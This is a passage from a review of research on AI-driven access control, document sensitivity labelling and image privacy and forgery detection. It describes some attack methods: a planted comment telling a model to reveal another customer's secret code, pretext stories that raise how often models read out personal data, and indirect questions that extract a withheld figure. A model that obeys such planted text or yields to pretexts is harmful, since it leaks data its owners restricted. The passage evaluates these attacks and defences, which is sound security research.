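Yesil, Tezel and Challenger (2026) take this approach in a later design, described in *BDI Agent-Based Access Control Reasoning for Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (FLAIRS conference proceedings) and tested on posters from six Belgian institutions. BDI (belief, desire, intention) agents are software agents that store facts as beliefs, hold goals and select plans by logical rules. These agents make the access decision, and language models only extract information for them from the text, logos and badges.

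The argument for this design is that probabilistic controls cannot give a company the certainty it needs. Logical rules always produce the same verdict from the same facts, and an auditor can check why. Text inside a poster also can't change how a rule is applied, though it might influence a model's decision. But the certainty covers only the reasoning from facts to verdict. Models still supply those facts by reading the poster, so an attacker who can make a model misread it could change the verdict without changing the rule.

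### Keeping restricted data out of the model

Another group of designs controls which information the model can draw on. A company may want to fine-tune a chatbot on internal documents that different employees have different rights to see. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can completely undo the company's access controls, because every employee then uses the same model, trained on all the data.

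*AC-LoRA* (2025) avoids the problem with adapters. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than $W$. Software can attach or remove the addition without retraining the base model.

The system trains a separate adapter on each dataset that has its own permissions. When an employee asks a question, it selects adapters based on how closely their documents match the question and whether the employee has permission to use them. If it selects several, it merges their responses according to their similarity scores. On two datasets, the system did as well as or better than leading methods of mixing adapters. The researchers also say it works for data other than text.

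An employee without permission for the payroll dataset gets answers from a model that was never trained on it, so no wording of the question can extract the data. This is much stronger protection than telling a model not to reveal payroll data. However, someone must first sort the documents by permission, which is a problem for unlabelled scans that nobody has sorted. A filing mistake is also harder to undo than a wrong entry in a database. If a payroll sheet ends up in the staff handbook dataset, moving the file isn't enough, because the handbook's adapter has already been trained on it and needs retraining.

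*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) uses adapters to control how much the model reveals. One adapter might reveal everything, another might mask personal details, and a third might apply differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's record can affect the output. An authorised request carries an access token, a digital credential that unlocks the sensitive knowledge. Other requests get an answer with the personal data removed or hidden. Such an answer is more useful than a refusal, but somebody still has to issue the tokens to the right people.

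### Encrypting parts of a picture

Different parts of an image may be meant for different people. *From See to Shield* (Akcay, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Nokia Bell Labs, divides the image into regions and protects each one separately.

The system detects sensitive regions such as faces, names and credit cards, using different models for different kinds. It gives each region a sensitivity score and places it in one of four groups. It encrypts the regions with a separate key for each group, then encrypts those keys with attribute-based encryption, which lets a user decrypt something only if the attributes in their own key satisfy a policy. A user cleared for the third group can also read the first two, but regions in the fourth stay encrypted.

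The protection stays with the image if somebody emails it to an outsider, unlike a shared drive's access check. It also avoids a weakness of blurring and pixelation, which attackers can sometimes reverse. On a laptop, detection took about six seconds per image and encryption about eleven, while decryption took less than one. Files grew by 38%. These delays and the larger files would be acceptable for many archives.

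Detection is the weak part. For birth dates, the best text classifier had an F1 score of 11.2%, and adding a rule that looks for nearby words such as "born" raised it to 45.1%. The object detector's average precision, which measures both finding and correctly labelling objects, was 89.7% on passports but 38.6% on credit cards. The introduction reports a "mean" score of up to 80.7% for outlining visual objects such as faces. In the results, that figure is one model's score on a single class, and the best unweighted mean is 46.6%.

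The detectors performed worst on some of the most sensitive classes, including signatures, medicine and physical disabilities. Akcay and colleagues attribute this largely to a shortage of training examples. That shortage will be hard to fix because people rarely publish private pictures.

A wrong attribute has the same effect here as in the poster system. In Akcay and colleagues' example of a driver's licence, birth dates belong to the fourth group and other dates to the third. Even with flawless cryptography, a user cleared for the third group can decrypt a birth date with a valid key if the detector mistakes it for an ordinary date, and the system doesn't encrypt the birth date at all if the detector classifies it as safe.

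### Withholding one fact from a document

A document's owner may want to share a report except for one figure. *Doc-PP* (Jang, Chang and Lee, 2026) tested whether multimodal models can answer questions about a document while withholding such a fact. GPT-5.2 picked out facts that an organisation might want to keep confidential from 90 public reports, mostly from business, finance and research. Each fact had a one-line policy against disclosing it. The tested model received the policy, a question and a few pages around the fact.

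Of the questions, 443 asked for the forbidden fact directly. Another 698 asked for a summary of something related, worded so that a complete answer would include the fact. The right response was to leave the fact out and answer the rest. The table shows how often each model disclosed the fact when given images of the pages.

| Model | Asked directly | Asked for a summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.1% | 25.7% |
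| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning version | 11.5% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.4% | 46.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 45.8% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, standard version | 75.6% | 93.5% |

Every model leaked more when the question was indirect. In one example, the policy forbids disclosing a company's revenue from the Middle East. The model reads the Middle East's percentage off a pie chart, finds total revenue in the text and multiplies them. Region-by-region encryption has the same weakness, since hiding the Middle East figure achieves little if the percentage and the total stay visible.

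These rates measure what models disclosed in their answers, not whether they let the right people open a file. The policies apply to every reader, so the test doesn't measure whether models can tell one requester from another. The summary questions are deliberately hard, and GPT-5.2 wrote both them and the policies, which may have helped its score. GPT-5-mini judged the answers. It agreed with human annotators 93% of the time, but that check covered the answers' completeness, not whether they leaked information. The tested models date from late 2025, and newer ones probably leak less.

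Jang and colleagues also report an "OCR paradox", in which giving a model text extracted by optical character recognition (OCR) instead of page images increases leakage. The results for the three reasoning models are weak evidence for it. On direct questions, leakage rose by about three percentage points for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL and fell by about three for Gemini 3 Pro. On summary questions, it barely changed for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL and fell by nine points for Gemini 3 Pro.

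Jang and colleagues propose a method in which the model breaks its draft answer into separate claims, checks each one against the policy and writes the final answer from those that pass. This reduced Gemini 3 Flash's leakage on summary questions from 64.6% to 30.5%, while asking the model to revise its whole draft reduced it only to 38.8%. For Mistral, the two methods were practically equal, at 41.6% and 41.9%.

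The claim-by-claim method also made Gemini's answers less complete. They covered 55.8% of the permitted points that a good answer should include, compared with 69.0% with the policy alone and 66.9% with revision. The model also generated about two and a half times as much text as without the method. These drawbacks might be acceptable for a board report, but three in ten answers still contained a leak, which is far too many.

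### Describing a boundary and enforcing it

In *Doc-PP*, the model could see the secret and had instructions not to repeat it. The alternative is to remove the secret before the model reads anything. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) compares the two approaches directly.

In one test, two customers, alpha and beta, share a system. A user who is allowed to see only alpha's data asks for a summary of it. The model's input contains alpha's document, a confidential note from beta containing a secret code, and a planted comment telling the model to reveal the code. One defence puts markers around the retrieved text and tells the model to treat it as data. Another, called provenance gating, checks which customer each record belongs to and removes beta's note before the input reaches the model.

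The code leaked in three of 16 runs (18.8%) with no defence, nine of 16 (56.2%) with markers, and none of 16 with provenance gating. Each set of 16 runs was split evenly between two very small models. That is too few runs to conclude that markers make leaks more likely, and larger models might obey the markers far more often.

The zero doesn't depend on the sample size in the same way, because a model cannot repeat a code that isn't in its input unless it happens to invent it. Alpay and Alpay express the difference as a formula for the overall risk of a leak,

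$$R = q\,p_{\text{open}} + (1-q)\,p_{\text{closed}}.$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the secret is still in the model's input after the defence is applied, $p_{\text{open}}$ is the probability of a leak if the secret is there, and $p_{\text{closed}}$ is the probability of a leak if it is not. An instruction in the prompt leaves $q$ at 1 and is meant to lower $p_{\text{open}}$, which depends on how the model behaves. Deleting the record lowers $q$, which an administrator can check by looking at the input.

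In the experiment, every record had a correct label naming its customer, so $q$ was zero. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that a real system may mislabel a passage or combine permitted and forbidden material in the same passage. If a multimodal model supplies the labels, $q$ depends on how often it mislabels. Suppose it records the wrong owner for a confidential poster, and the gate lets the poster through to someone at the wrong university. The model that writes the answer has been told that this person is entitled to the poster, so it has no basis for withholding its contents, and $p_{\text{open}}$ is probably close to 1 for that request.

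## Judging whether an image is private or genuine

Most pictures in an organisation's files, unlike the Belgian posters, have no badge showing how sensitive they are, so a model has to judge their sensitivity from what they show. When people attach a picture to a request as proof, such as a photo of an identity card or a receipt, the model has to judge whether the picture is genuine.

### Sorting private photos from public ones

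Baia, Xompero and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification*, asked three open multimodal models whether photos were private. The models worked zero-shot, with an instruction but no worked examples or training for this task. An organisation that simply points a general model at its files would use it the same way.

The researchers compared LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters), Phi-3.5-Vision (4.2 billion) and MiniCPM-Llama (8.5 billion) with S2P, a specialised network of about 24 million parameters that takes only the image as input and relates privacy to the type of scene. Parameters are the numbers that a network adjusts during training.

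The photos came from two public collections. PrivacyAlert has 1,796 test images, a quarter of them private, and IPD has 6,912, a third of them private. PrivacyAlert's annotators imagined that they had taken each photo and were about to post it on a social network. They called it private if only they and a few trusted people should see it. This gives each photo one of two sensitivity labels, but the test involves no access decisions because no particular person is asking to see the photo. The labels may also be poorly suited to an office. A picture of a couple embracing would probably count as private, while a photographed price list that a company wants to hide from competitors might not.

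The table shows each general model with its best-performing settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of private images and the share of public images that a model classifies correctly, so a program that gives every image the same label scores 50%.

| Model | PrivacyAlert: private images missed | PrivacyAlert: public images flagged | PrivacyAlert: balanced accuracy | IPD: private images missed | IPD: public images flagged | IPD: balanced accuracy |
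|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2P (specialised) | 36.9% | 12.3% | 75.4% | 27.6% | 11.6% | 80.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10.7% | 42.6% | 73.4% | 29.5% | 27.9% | 71.3% |
| MiniCPM-Llama | 32.7% | 32.0% | 67.7% | 43.1% | 41.2% | 57.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 57.1% | 9.3% | 66.8% | 68.3% | 6.6% | 62.6% |

On IPD, S2P missed fewer private images than LLaVA and wrongly flagged fewer public ones. On PrivacyAlert, S2P led by only two points. Someone guarding files might prefer LLaVA there because it missed far fewer private images, but it also raised many false alarms. At these error rates, in an archive where one picture in 20 is private, about 90% of the pictures LLaVA flagged would be public. The share for S2P would also be high, at 79%.

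Another specialised system, GMMF, did better than both on PrivacyAlert, with a balanced accuracy of 82.7%. However, it also uses the tags people attach to photos online, which office scans rarely have.

S2P needed less than 9 milliseconds per image on a modest graphics card. LLaVA needed about half a second on a much more powerful one. Of the other two models, one took two seconds and MiniCPM took nearly five. Baia and colleagues call S2P a hundred times faster, but the ratios range from about 57 to 526, and even those are rough because the hardware differed. Half a second hardly matters for a single request, but labelling a million stored images would take S2P about two and a half hours, LLaVA almost six days and MiniCPM more than seven weeks.

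S2P does better partly because its developers trained it for this task, so it could learn roughly where annotators set the threshold. The general models are also small and old by 2026 standards, so the ranking may not hold for the largest current ones.

### Compression, bad light and noise

Files in an archive are often compressed, badly lit or noisy. Baia and colleagues degraded the PrivacyAlert images in these ways and reran S2P, LLaVA and Phi-3.5-Vision. (They left out MiniCPM because its scores were already low.)

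JPEG compression made little difference to any of the three, even at a quality setting of 25 out of 100. S2P got worse with heavy noise and when the images were much darker. LLaVA was affected least, although salt noise, which scatters white specks over the picture, made it flag more public images as private. It rarely misclassified a private image that it had classified correctly in the clean version. An access system using it would therefore wrongly deny more requests but wrongly grant few additional ones.

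Phi-3.5-Vision appeared steady under changes of lighting and fairly steady under noise, partly because the researchers counted any answer without a clear yes or no as "private". These failures to answer, scored as if they were cautious judgements, rose from 127 of the 1,796 images to 601 under the strongest Gaussian noise, which adds random variation to every pixel.

In *REVAL*, a benchmark of 26 models, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found similarly small effects on general questions about pictures. Corrupting the images lowered GPT-4o's score only from 75.7 to 75.5, for example. Both results concern what a picture shows as a whole. Noise that leaves a beach easy to recognize may hide a faint "confidential" stamp, so the tests provide little evidence about text-heavy scans. They also used random damage, which is much milder than changes an attacker calculates to mislead the model.

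### Which private content models overlook

The labels "private" and "public" cover very different things, some of which Zhang and colleagues tested separately in March 2025. They asked models in one test whether an image was likely to contain private information, and in another to read the information out. The table gives the results for the two closed models.

| Content of the image | GPT-4o: flagged as private | Gemini 1.5 Pro: flagged as private | GPT-4o: refused to read out | Gemini 1.5 Pro: refused to read out |
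|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Home address | 96% | 92% | 100% | 47% |
| Government document | 73% | 56% | 62% | 42% |
| Licence plate | 59% | 74% | 91% | 4% |
| Phone number | 40% | 41% | 26% | 5% |

Both models recognised credit cards and home addresses almost every time but missed most phone numbers. Some open models did much worse. Phi-3-Vision, for example, flagged 1% of licence plates and none of the government documents.

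Some of these misses are defensible, since a phone number on a shop sign isn't private and the government documents were all publicly available. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only a few dozen images of each kind.

Recognising private content and withholding it turned out to be separate abilities, so a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the other. Gemini flagged about three quarters of the licence plates but refused only 4% of requests to read them out, while GPT-4o flagged fewer plates but refused nearly all the requests.

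Phone numbers were still poorly protected a year later. For *VisualLeakBench*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images of office sticky notes, each with one piece of invented personal data from eight categories, including passwords, birth dates and US social security numbers. (Another 500 images contained written requests for harmful content, to test whether models would refuse them.) The user claimed to have written the note but to be unable to read the handwriting, and asked the model what was written on it. The researchers counted a leak if the exact data appeared anywhere in the reply.

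GPT-5.2 disclosed all the birth dates, 88% of the email addresses and 86% of the phone numbers, but only 2% of the credit card numbers and 1.4% of the social security numbers. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models to refuse particular formats without the models learning a general idea of privacy. A staff list with names, birth dates and mobile numbers contains none of the well-protected formats, though most employers would restrict it.

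Overall, GPT-5.2 disclosed the data in 38.2% of the images, Claude 4 Sonnet in 74.4%, Gemini 3 Flash in 60.6% and Grok-4 in 20.4%. In 331 of its 372 leaks, Claude wrote out the data and then added a warning about sharing it. A checker that searched replies for cautious language would have missed most of these leaks and put Claude's disclosure rate at about 28%.

These rates measure how often the model disclosed content, not how often it was wrong to do so. If the user wrote the note, as claimed, reading it out is helpful and harms nobody, but the model has no way to check the claim.

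### The same request in different words

Wang and colleagues also varied the user's story on a sample of 96 images. Claude 4 disclosed the data 86.5% of the time when the user claimed to be unable to read their own handwriting, 71.9% when the user claimed a visual impairment, and 38.5% when the user claimed to own the data and need it for compliance. GPT-5.2 disclosed it least often with the handwriting story (36.5%) and most often with the visual impairment story (72.9%). Only Grok-4 was unaffected, with a rate of 18.8% for all three stories.

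A judge with this weakness cannot apply one policy consistently. Two employees with the same rights could ask for the same scan and get different answers because one mentioned compliance. An employee who was refused could also rephrase the request, so the average success rate over several wordings understates the risk. Someone who tried all three stories on Claude would have obtained the data from at least 86.5% of the notes, the rate for the most successful story alone.

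The operator can remove this problem by building every question from a fixed template and keeping the requester's words away from the model, so that everyone faces the same question. But the operator still has to choose the wording, and Baia and colleagues' results show that much depends on that choice.

LLaVA gave its best results with the short question "Is this image likely to contain private information?" A longer instruction, based on the one given to PrivacyAlert's annotators, explained the social network scenario and what "private" meant. On IPD, it raised the share of private images that LLaVA missed from 29.5% to 89.8%. On PrivacyAlert, misses rose from 10.7% to 48.4%, but overall accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 81.5%, because LLaVA flagged fewer public images. An administrator who compared the two prompts by accuracy on PrivacyAlert would have chosen the one that missed over four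 times as many private images.

With MiniCPM, the software that interpreted the replies mattered even more. The short question produced no clear yes or no for 92% of the IPD images, so the software's rule for unclear replies decided how most images were classified. The system caught 91% of the private images when the software counted unclear replies as private, and under 2% when it counted them as public.

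A defensive system prompt, an instruction from the operator that comes before the user's request, doesn't reliably fix this either. When Wang and colleagues added one, leakage on the sticky notes fell to zero for GPT-5.2 and Grok-4 and to 2.2% for Claude 4, but stayed at 60.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The same prompt worked on other inputs. It cut Gemini's leakage from 50% to zero on 24 real screenshots, although with so few screenshots the true rate could still be as high as 14%. It also cut leakage to zero when the researchers supplied the data as plain text. They conclude that something about the synthetic sticky notes stopped the prompt from working. That may be right, but identical leakage with and without the prompt is odd even if the prompt does very little, and a technical fault in the sticky-note run would also explain it.

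In either case, a company that tested Gemini on only one of these inputs would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others. Before relying on a prompt, an operator needs to measure both error rates on a labelled sample of its own files, and again whenever the model or the prompt's wording changes.

### Pictures submitted as proof

Good forgeries of identity documents have become cheap. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Pavan Kumar and Ramachandra, 2026) describes OnlyFake, an underground service that sold realistic images of passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 of them.

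Das and colleagues also tested whether multimodal models could spot forged cards. They copied the layouts of real identity documents, replaced the text and faces with generative editing tools, and printed 140 fake cards on plastic. They photographed each card with four devices, for 560 images, and added 136 images of genuine documents. On 1 June 2026, they asked four models to judge each image and state their confidence.

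| Model | Forgeries accepted | Genuine cards rejected | Genuine cards rejected if only 5% of forgeries may pass | Genuine cards rejected if only 1% may pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.1% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 37.1% | 0% | 58.8% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 17.6% | 59.3% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.7% | 2.9% | 100% | 100% |

At the default threshold, the models accepted between a quarter and just over a third of the forgeries. The last two columns show the results when the operator requires more confidence before accepting a card. To let through only one forgery in 100, even the best model would have to reject nearly three quarters of the genuine cards. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have to reject all of them, because it gave some forgeries confidence scores as high as those it gave genuine cards.

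The test has some weaknesses. Four photos of one card are not independent, so the sample is smaller than it looks. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini also have the same acceptance rate, average score and spread on forgeries, down to the last digit, which looks like a copying error. These models were no longer the newest in June 2026, and later ones may do better.

This time, the specialised systems did not perform best. The five in the comparison accepted 25% to 32% of the forgeries but rejected 32% to 82% of the genuine cards. Most were trained on older collections of fakes, often simple printouts or photos of screens. Privacy law makes real identity documents hard to use in research, so training data rarely resemble what a verification service receives.

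The best evidence on receipts comes from *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of photos that people submit in civil disputes. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef collected 200 real photos, including 20 of receipts and similar records, and had six image generators recreate each one. They then asked four models and 136 people without forensic training which images were real.

None of the models rejected a real photo, but they caught only 32% (GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL) to 58% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the fakes. Their perfect record on real photos is not as impressive as it seems, because a model that labels most images real will seldom reject a real one. The people caught 65% of the fakes but rejected 36% of the real photos.

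The overall detection rates depend on which image generators were tested. On average, the models caught 98% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 6% of those from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. A forger can choose the generator, so 6% is the more relevant figure for a deliberate attack. The models were also looking specifically for generated images. A model that reads a receipt while making some other decision would probably catch even fewer fakes.

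Gemini 3 Flash classified 90% of the receipts correctly. It never rejected a real photo, so all its errors were missed fakes, and it must have caught about 88% of the fake receipts. People rejected 51% of the real receipts and missed 29% of the fake ones. These results are encouraging for the model, but the sample contained only 20 real receipts, and some of the fakes came from generators whose images are easy to detect.

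Deferring low-confidence cases to a human would not have helped much. All four models were less accurate when they stated higher confidence, so the human would have received the cases the models were more likely to get right. Adding a second model would also help little, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Human errors were largely unrelated to the models' errors, which is a better reason to involve a person, although a person who rejects a third of the real photos will create other problems.

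A forger can change the amount on a real receipt instead of generating a new one. There is little evidence on how well models detect such edits. *From Sharp Eyes to Expert Mind* (2026) reports that multimodal models are still worse than specialised ones at finding subtle changes to text in document images. According to *Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (2026), an entry in a competition on detecting forged documents, specialised visual detectors find visual edits well but cannot detect changes of meaning. For instance, a multimodal model might detect that a receipt's items no longer add up to its total, while a visual detector finds the altered digits.

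For many requests, the organisation can check the claim without judging the image. An accounts department can look up a receipt number, and an employer can check its own staff list. Some identity documents have a chip that an electronic reader can verify cryptographically. Das and colleagues describe this check as resistant to visual forgery but impractical for many remote checks. Tan and colleagues recommend using Content Credentials (signed records of where an image came from) alongside trained human reviewers and screening by models.

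## Assigning sensitivity labels to documents

Organisations label documents so that software can act on the label. In Google Drive, according to Google, an administrator writes data loss prevention rules, each with conditions and an action, and the software runs them whenever someone modifies a file. One rule might put the label "confidential" on any file that contains a passport number, and another might stop anyone from sharing a file with that label outside the company. These must be separate rules because Google doesn't allow one rule to use a label as both condition and action. Microsoft's labels can also encrypt a file and limit what particular people may do with it.

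The sharing rule checks a document's label, not its contents, so if a board paper is labeled "public", the rule allows it to be released. The poster system had the same weakness, since a correct rule could rely on an incorrect record of the owner.

### What patterns miss

Most labelling software looks for text in a known format. The last digit of a payment card number, for example, is a checksum calculated from the other digits, so software can discard most strings that only look like card numbers. One random 16-digit number in ten still passes the check, and so does the sample number in a tutorial on taking payments. An email that reads "we announce the takeover on Thursday" has no format to match. Google's *DLP for Drive FAQ* explains that the product turns its templates into regular expressions (formal descriptions of text patterns) and uses other content to estimate how likely a match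 is. Google adds that it can't guarantee to catch all sensitive data.

Whether data is sensitive can depend on context even when its format is recognisable. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, report on a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in which annotators marked personal data by hand. They treat a home address as sensitive and a business address as harmless, but none of the four automatic detectors they tested distinguishes the two. US social security numbers should be much easier to detect, yet Amazon's detector found only 77% of the documents that contained one, and Microsoft Azure's found 70%. Google's found 93%, and Presidio, an open-source tool, found 97%. Some of the misses are probably due to the pages being old scans.

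In *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat*, a paper for the SANS security training institute, Davis (2026) makes a similar complaint about commercial products, which use some machine learning but still rely on regular expressions or keywords for most of their detection. Davis is concerned with employees who upload company files to chatbots, since the upload is the company's last chance to stop the data from leaving. Davis hypothesizes that both large and small language models can classify such material well. Small models are of interest because a company can run them on its own computers.

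### A model that runs on the company's own machine

A company must send a document to an outside server before a cloud model can check whether the document may leave the company. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, gives this as the reason for building TorchSight, an open-source scanner that runs entirely on local hardware. The argument is strongest for hospitals and for military networks with no internet connection, and weaker for a firm that already keeps all its files on Microsoft's or Google's servers.

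TorchSight uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned with the low-rank adapters described earlier. A compressed copy runs on a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory and takes 4.4 seconds per document. TorchSight sorts text into seven categories (personal information, credentials such as passwords, financial, medical, confidential, malicious and safe) and 51 subcategories. The 78,358 training examples include emails from Enron, company filings and public descriptions of software flaws. GPT-4 wrote more than half of them, including about 6,000 hard cases, such as harmless documents that look dangerous.

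The main test used 1,000 synthetic documents, a quarter of them safe. A second, external test used 500 documents from public collections.

| System | Correct category | Safe documents flagged | Correct subcategory | Correct category, external test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchSight | 95.0% | 2.0% | 48.2% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, not fine-tuned | 86.3% | not given | 19.0% | 86.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79.9% | 22.4% | 22.5% | not given |
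| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.9% | 33.2% | 23.0% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5 | 76.9% | 48.8% | 11.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4% | 63.2% | 21.0% | 82.0% |
| 48 regular expressions | 52.7% | 12.8% | not applicable | not given |

The 95% figure understates how well TorchSight would work for data loss prevention. It misfiled 32 of the 100 medical documents, 22 as personal information and ten as confidential, but a company that blocks every category except "safe" would still have stopped them all. The published precision and recall figures show that the other 18 errors were seven malicious files labelled safe, five safe documents labelled malicious, and six documents with credentials labelled malicious. TorchSight therefore labelled none of the 600 documents with sensitive contents as safe. The misfiled medical records would matter, though, at a company that lets its payroll office send out personal information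 but not health records.

Subcategory labels are much less reliable, so a rule that treated laboratory results differently from insurance forms would often use the wrong label. GPT-5's score of 11.6% is low partly because it invented sensible labels that weren't on the list.

The regular expressions scored zero on medical and confidential documents because they match only things like access keys, card numbers and attack code. A commercial product would add keyword lists, and the word "diagnosis" alone would find some of the medical files. The regular expressions did, however, raise fewer false alarms on safe documents than any of the four commercial models.

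The commercial models had some disadvantages in the test. TorchSight had trained on the exact prompt that all the systems received, as Dobrovolskyi acknowledges, and on the same scheme of categories. Parts of that scheme are conventions. For instance, it counts entries from the US government's public database of software flaws as malicious, although anyone may read them, and GPT-5 classified only 51% of these as the scheme requires. Qwen without fine-tuning also beat all the commercial models on the main test, which is more likely to reflect the prompt and the scheme than a general advantage over Claude or GPT-5.

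Five of the six kinds of document in the external test also appear in TorchSight's training data. Only the sixth, a set of 100 medical transcriptions, was completely new to it. TorchSight put 82 of them in the right category and labeled the other 18 personal information. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini, GPT-5 and the untuned Qwen all categorized all 100 correctly, so fine-tuning made categorization less accurate on this set.

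The benchmark's labels are imperfect too. Two reviewers relabelled 200 documents without seeing the original labels. The model disagreed with the benchmark on 25 of these, and the reviewers judged the benchmark's label wrong in 15 cases and the model's in ten. The paper gives the model's corrected accuracy as 90.8% on 195 unambiguous documents, although ten errors in 195 would make it about 95%.

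TorchSight reads only the first 6,000 characters of a text file, about two printed pages. It reads a PDF's text layer, so it has nothing to classify in a scan without one.

### When the label is still in the text

TorchSight classified every confidential document correctly. However, its scheme lists "TOP SECRET" markings among the typical contents of that category, and a document is easy to classify when its classification is printed on it. Because the training text still contains the answer, the model can learn to find the marking and ignore everything else, a problem researchers call label leakage.

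Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, measured how far leakage can inflate a score. They used US diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks, to which officials had assigned a classification at the time of writing. The researchers counted cables with a formal restriction, from "limited official use" to "secret", as sensitive. They then removed three kinds of mark from the text:

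- letter codes at the start of paragraphs, such as (C) for confidential
- statements such as "is classified SECRET"
- repeated notices about who may receive the cable

They left such words alone where they belonged to the subject, as in a cable about a confidentiality agreement.

One method in the paper was a simple classifier that scores words by how often they occur in a document and how rare they are elsewhere, then adds up a learned weight for each. It reached 99.0% accuracy on the raw cables and 86.3% on a cleaned set of 16,000. A fall of nearly 13 points is hard to explain without the marks, although the paper gives scores before and after cleaning only for this method, and the raw and cleaned sets may not contain exactly the same cables. The best model on the cleaned set was BERT, an older and much smaller language model, with 89.1%. Its precision and recall imply that it missed about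 13% of the sensitive cables and wrongly flagged about 8% of the non-sensitive ones.

A model trained on marked files could do worse than 86% on unmarked ones, because it might learn to rely on markings such as "(C)" that unmarked files lack. The model that scored 86% was trained on text with the markings removed, so it had to learn other cues. A company needs a model for its unmarked files, since a keyword search can find the marked ones.

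Removing the marks doesn't guarantee that the model learns what makes a document sensitive. In the cleaned set, the median sensitive cable has 276 words and the median non-sensitive one has 64. Zainab and colleagues report that length alone predicts the label much less well than their models do. They also found that the most heavily weighted words are ordinary English, with no classification terms. That is good evidence that the marks are gone, but a model could still rely on topic or style. It might recognise the sort of cable officials usually classified and miss a secret in a routine message about travel.

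### Document type is a different question

A document's type alone doesn't determine how sensitive it is. An invoice may be harmless, or it may reveal the price of an unannounced project. Type can still be a useful attribute, for example in a rule that only the personnel department may open CVs. A page's layout often shows its type more clearly than its words do.

Heyne, Frikel and Riccio (2026), in *Multimodal Approaches for Visually-Rich Document Type Classification*, compared four models on RVL-CDIP, the collection that Larson and Leach audited. It consists of scanned pages from the files of US tobacco companies, sorted into 16 types such as letter, form and budget. On the 40,000 test pages, the four models' accuracy was:

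| Model | What it receives | Preparation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donut | Page image | Fine-tuned on RVL-CDIP | 95% |
| LayoutLMv3 | Page image, text and position of each word | Fine-tuned on RVL-CDIP | 90% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Page image | Prompt only | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | Extracted text | Prompt only | 55% |

The two specialised models scored highest, but they had been fine-tuned on the collection's training pages, while the Qwen models received only a list of the 16 names. The quality of the fine-tuning mattered a great deal, as two other public versions of LayoutLMv3 scored 83% and 65%, the second below Qwen3-VL. Comparing the two Qwen models gives better evidence of the value of seeing the page, because neither was fine-tuned. For handwritten pages, the F1 score was 0.75 with the image and 0.38 with extracted text. For CVs, which contain telltale words, the scores were closer,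 at 0.98 and 0.88.

Larson and Leach's audit casts doubt on what these scores measure. They found that about 10.5% of the collection's labels are wrong, with error rates ranging from 1.5% for pages labelled as CVs to 31.3% for those labelled as letters. If the test pages have the same overall error rate, a model that identified every page correctly would score only about 89.5%. Donut, which scored 95%, must then have reproduced some of the wrong labels. It could have learned them in training, because 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages.

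The original release also did not define the 16 types. Its CV class includes scanned business cards, and its advertisement class includes scripts for radio spots. A fine-tuned model can learn these labeling conventions from examples, but a prompted model has no access to them, so part of the 20-point gap between Donut and Qwen3-VL may come from the conventions rather than from document understanding.

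RVL-CDIP also has label leakage. Because its pages came from litigation, 92% are stamped with identification codes. A classifier given only features of these codes identified the document type 69% of the time, and a leading model lost 11 points when researchers removed the codes. Image-only models also lost up to 28 points on documents from other sources, while text models lost three or four. Layout therefore helps most when a company's documents resemble the training pages.

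Some of the defects lower scores rather than inflate them. When Larson and Leach corrected all of them together and retrained 13 models, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points, and LayoutLMv3 scored highest at 96.5%. That figure is probably a fair measure of how well it recognises types of tobacco-company pages.

The same audit shows that a document's type is only loosely connected to its sensitivity. Sensitive personal data appears on 15,956 pages, 4% of the collection, and is most concentrated in CVs. In an earlier sample, 43.6% of the CVs contained a date of birth, but only 7.7% contained a social security number. The annotators also found personal data in invoices and employment forms. A model could correctly identify the type of all these pages without detecting any of the personal data.

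### Files that the software doesn't read

Commercial products inspect only certain files, and the limits depend on where the file is stored. The table shows the limits that Microsoft and Google list for their main storage services.

| | Google Drive | Microsoft SharePoint and OneDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Google's own formats, PDFs, Office files and many others | For automatic labels: PDFs and current Word, PowerPoint and Excel formats |
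| Image files | Yes, in common formats | Only with a paid option, for data loss prevention but not automatic sensitivity labels |
| Images embedded in documents | Not stated | Only with the paid option, in Word, PowerPoint and Excel files |
| Size limits | 50 MB for files not in Google's own formats; first 10 MB of extracted text | 50 MB per image; first 2 million characters that the image scan extracts |
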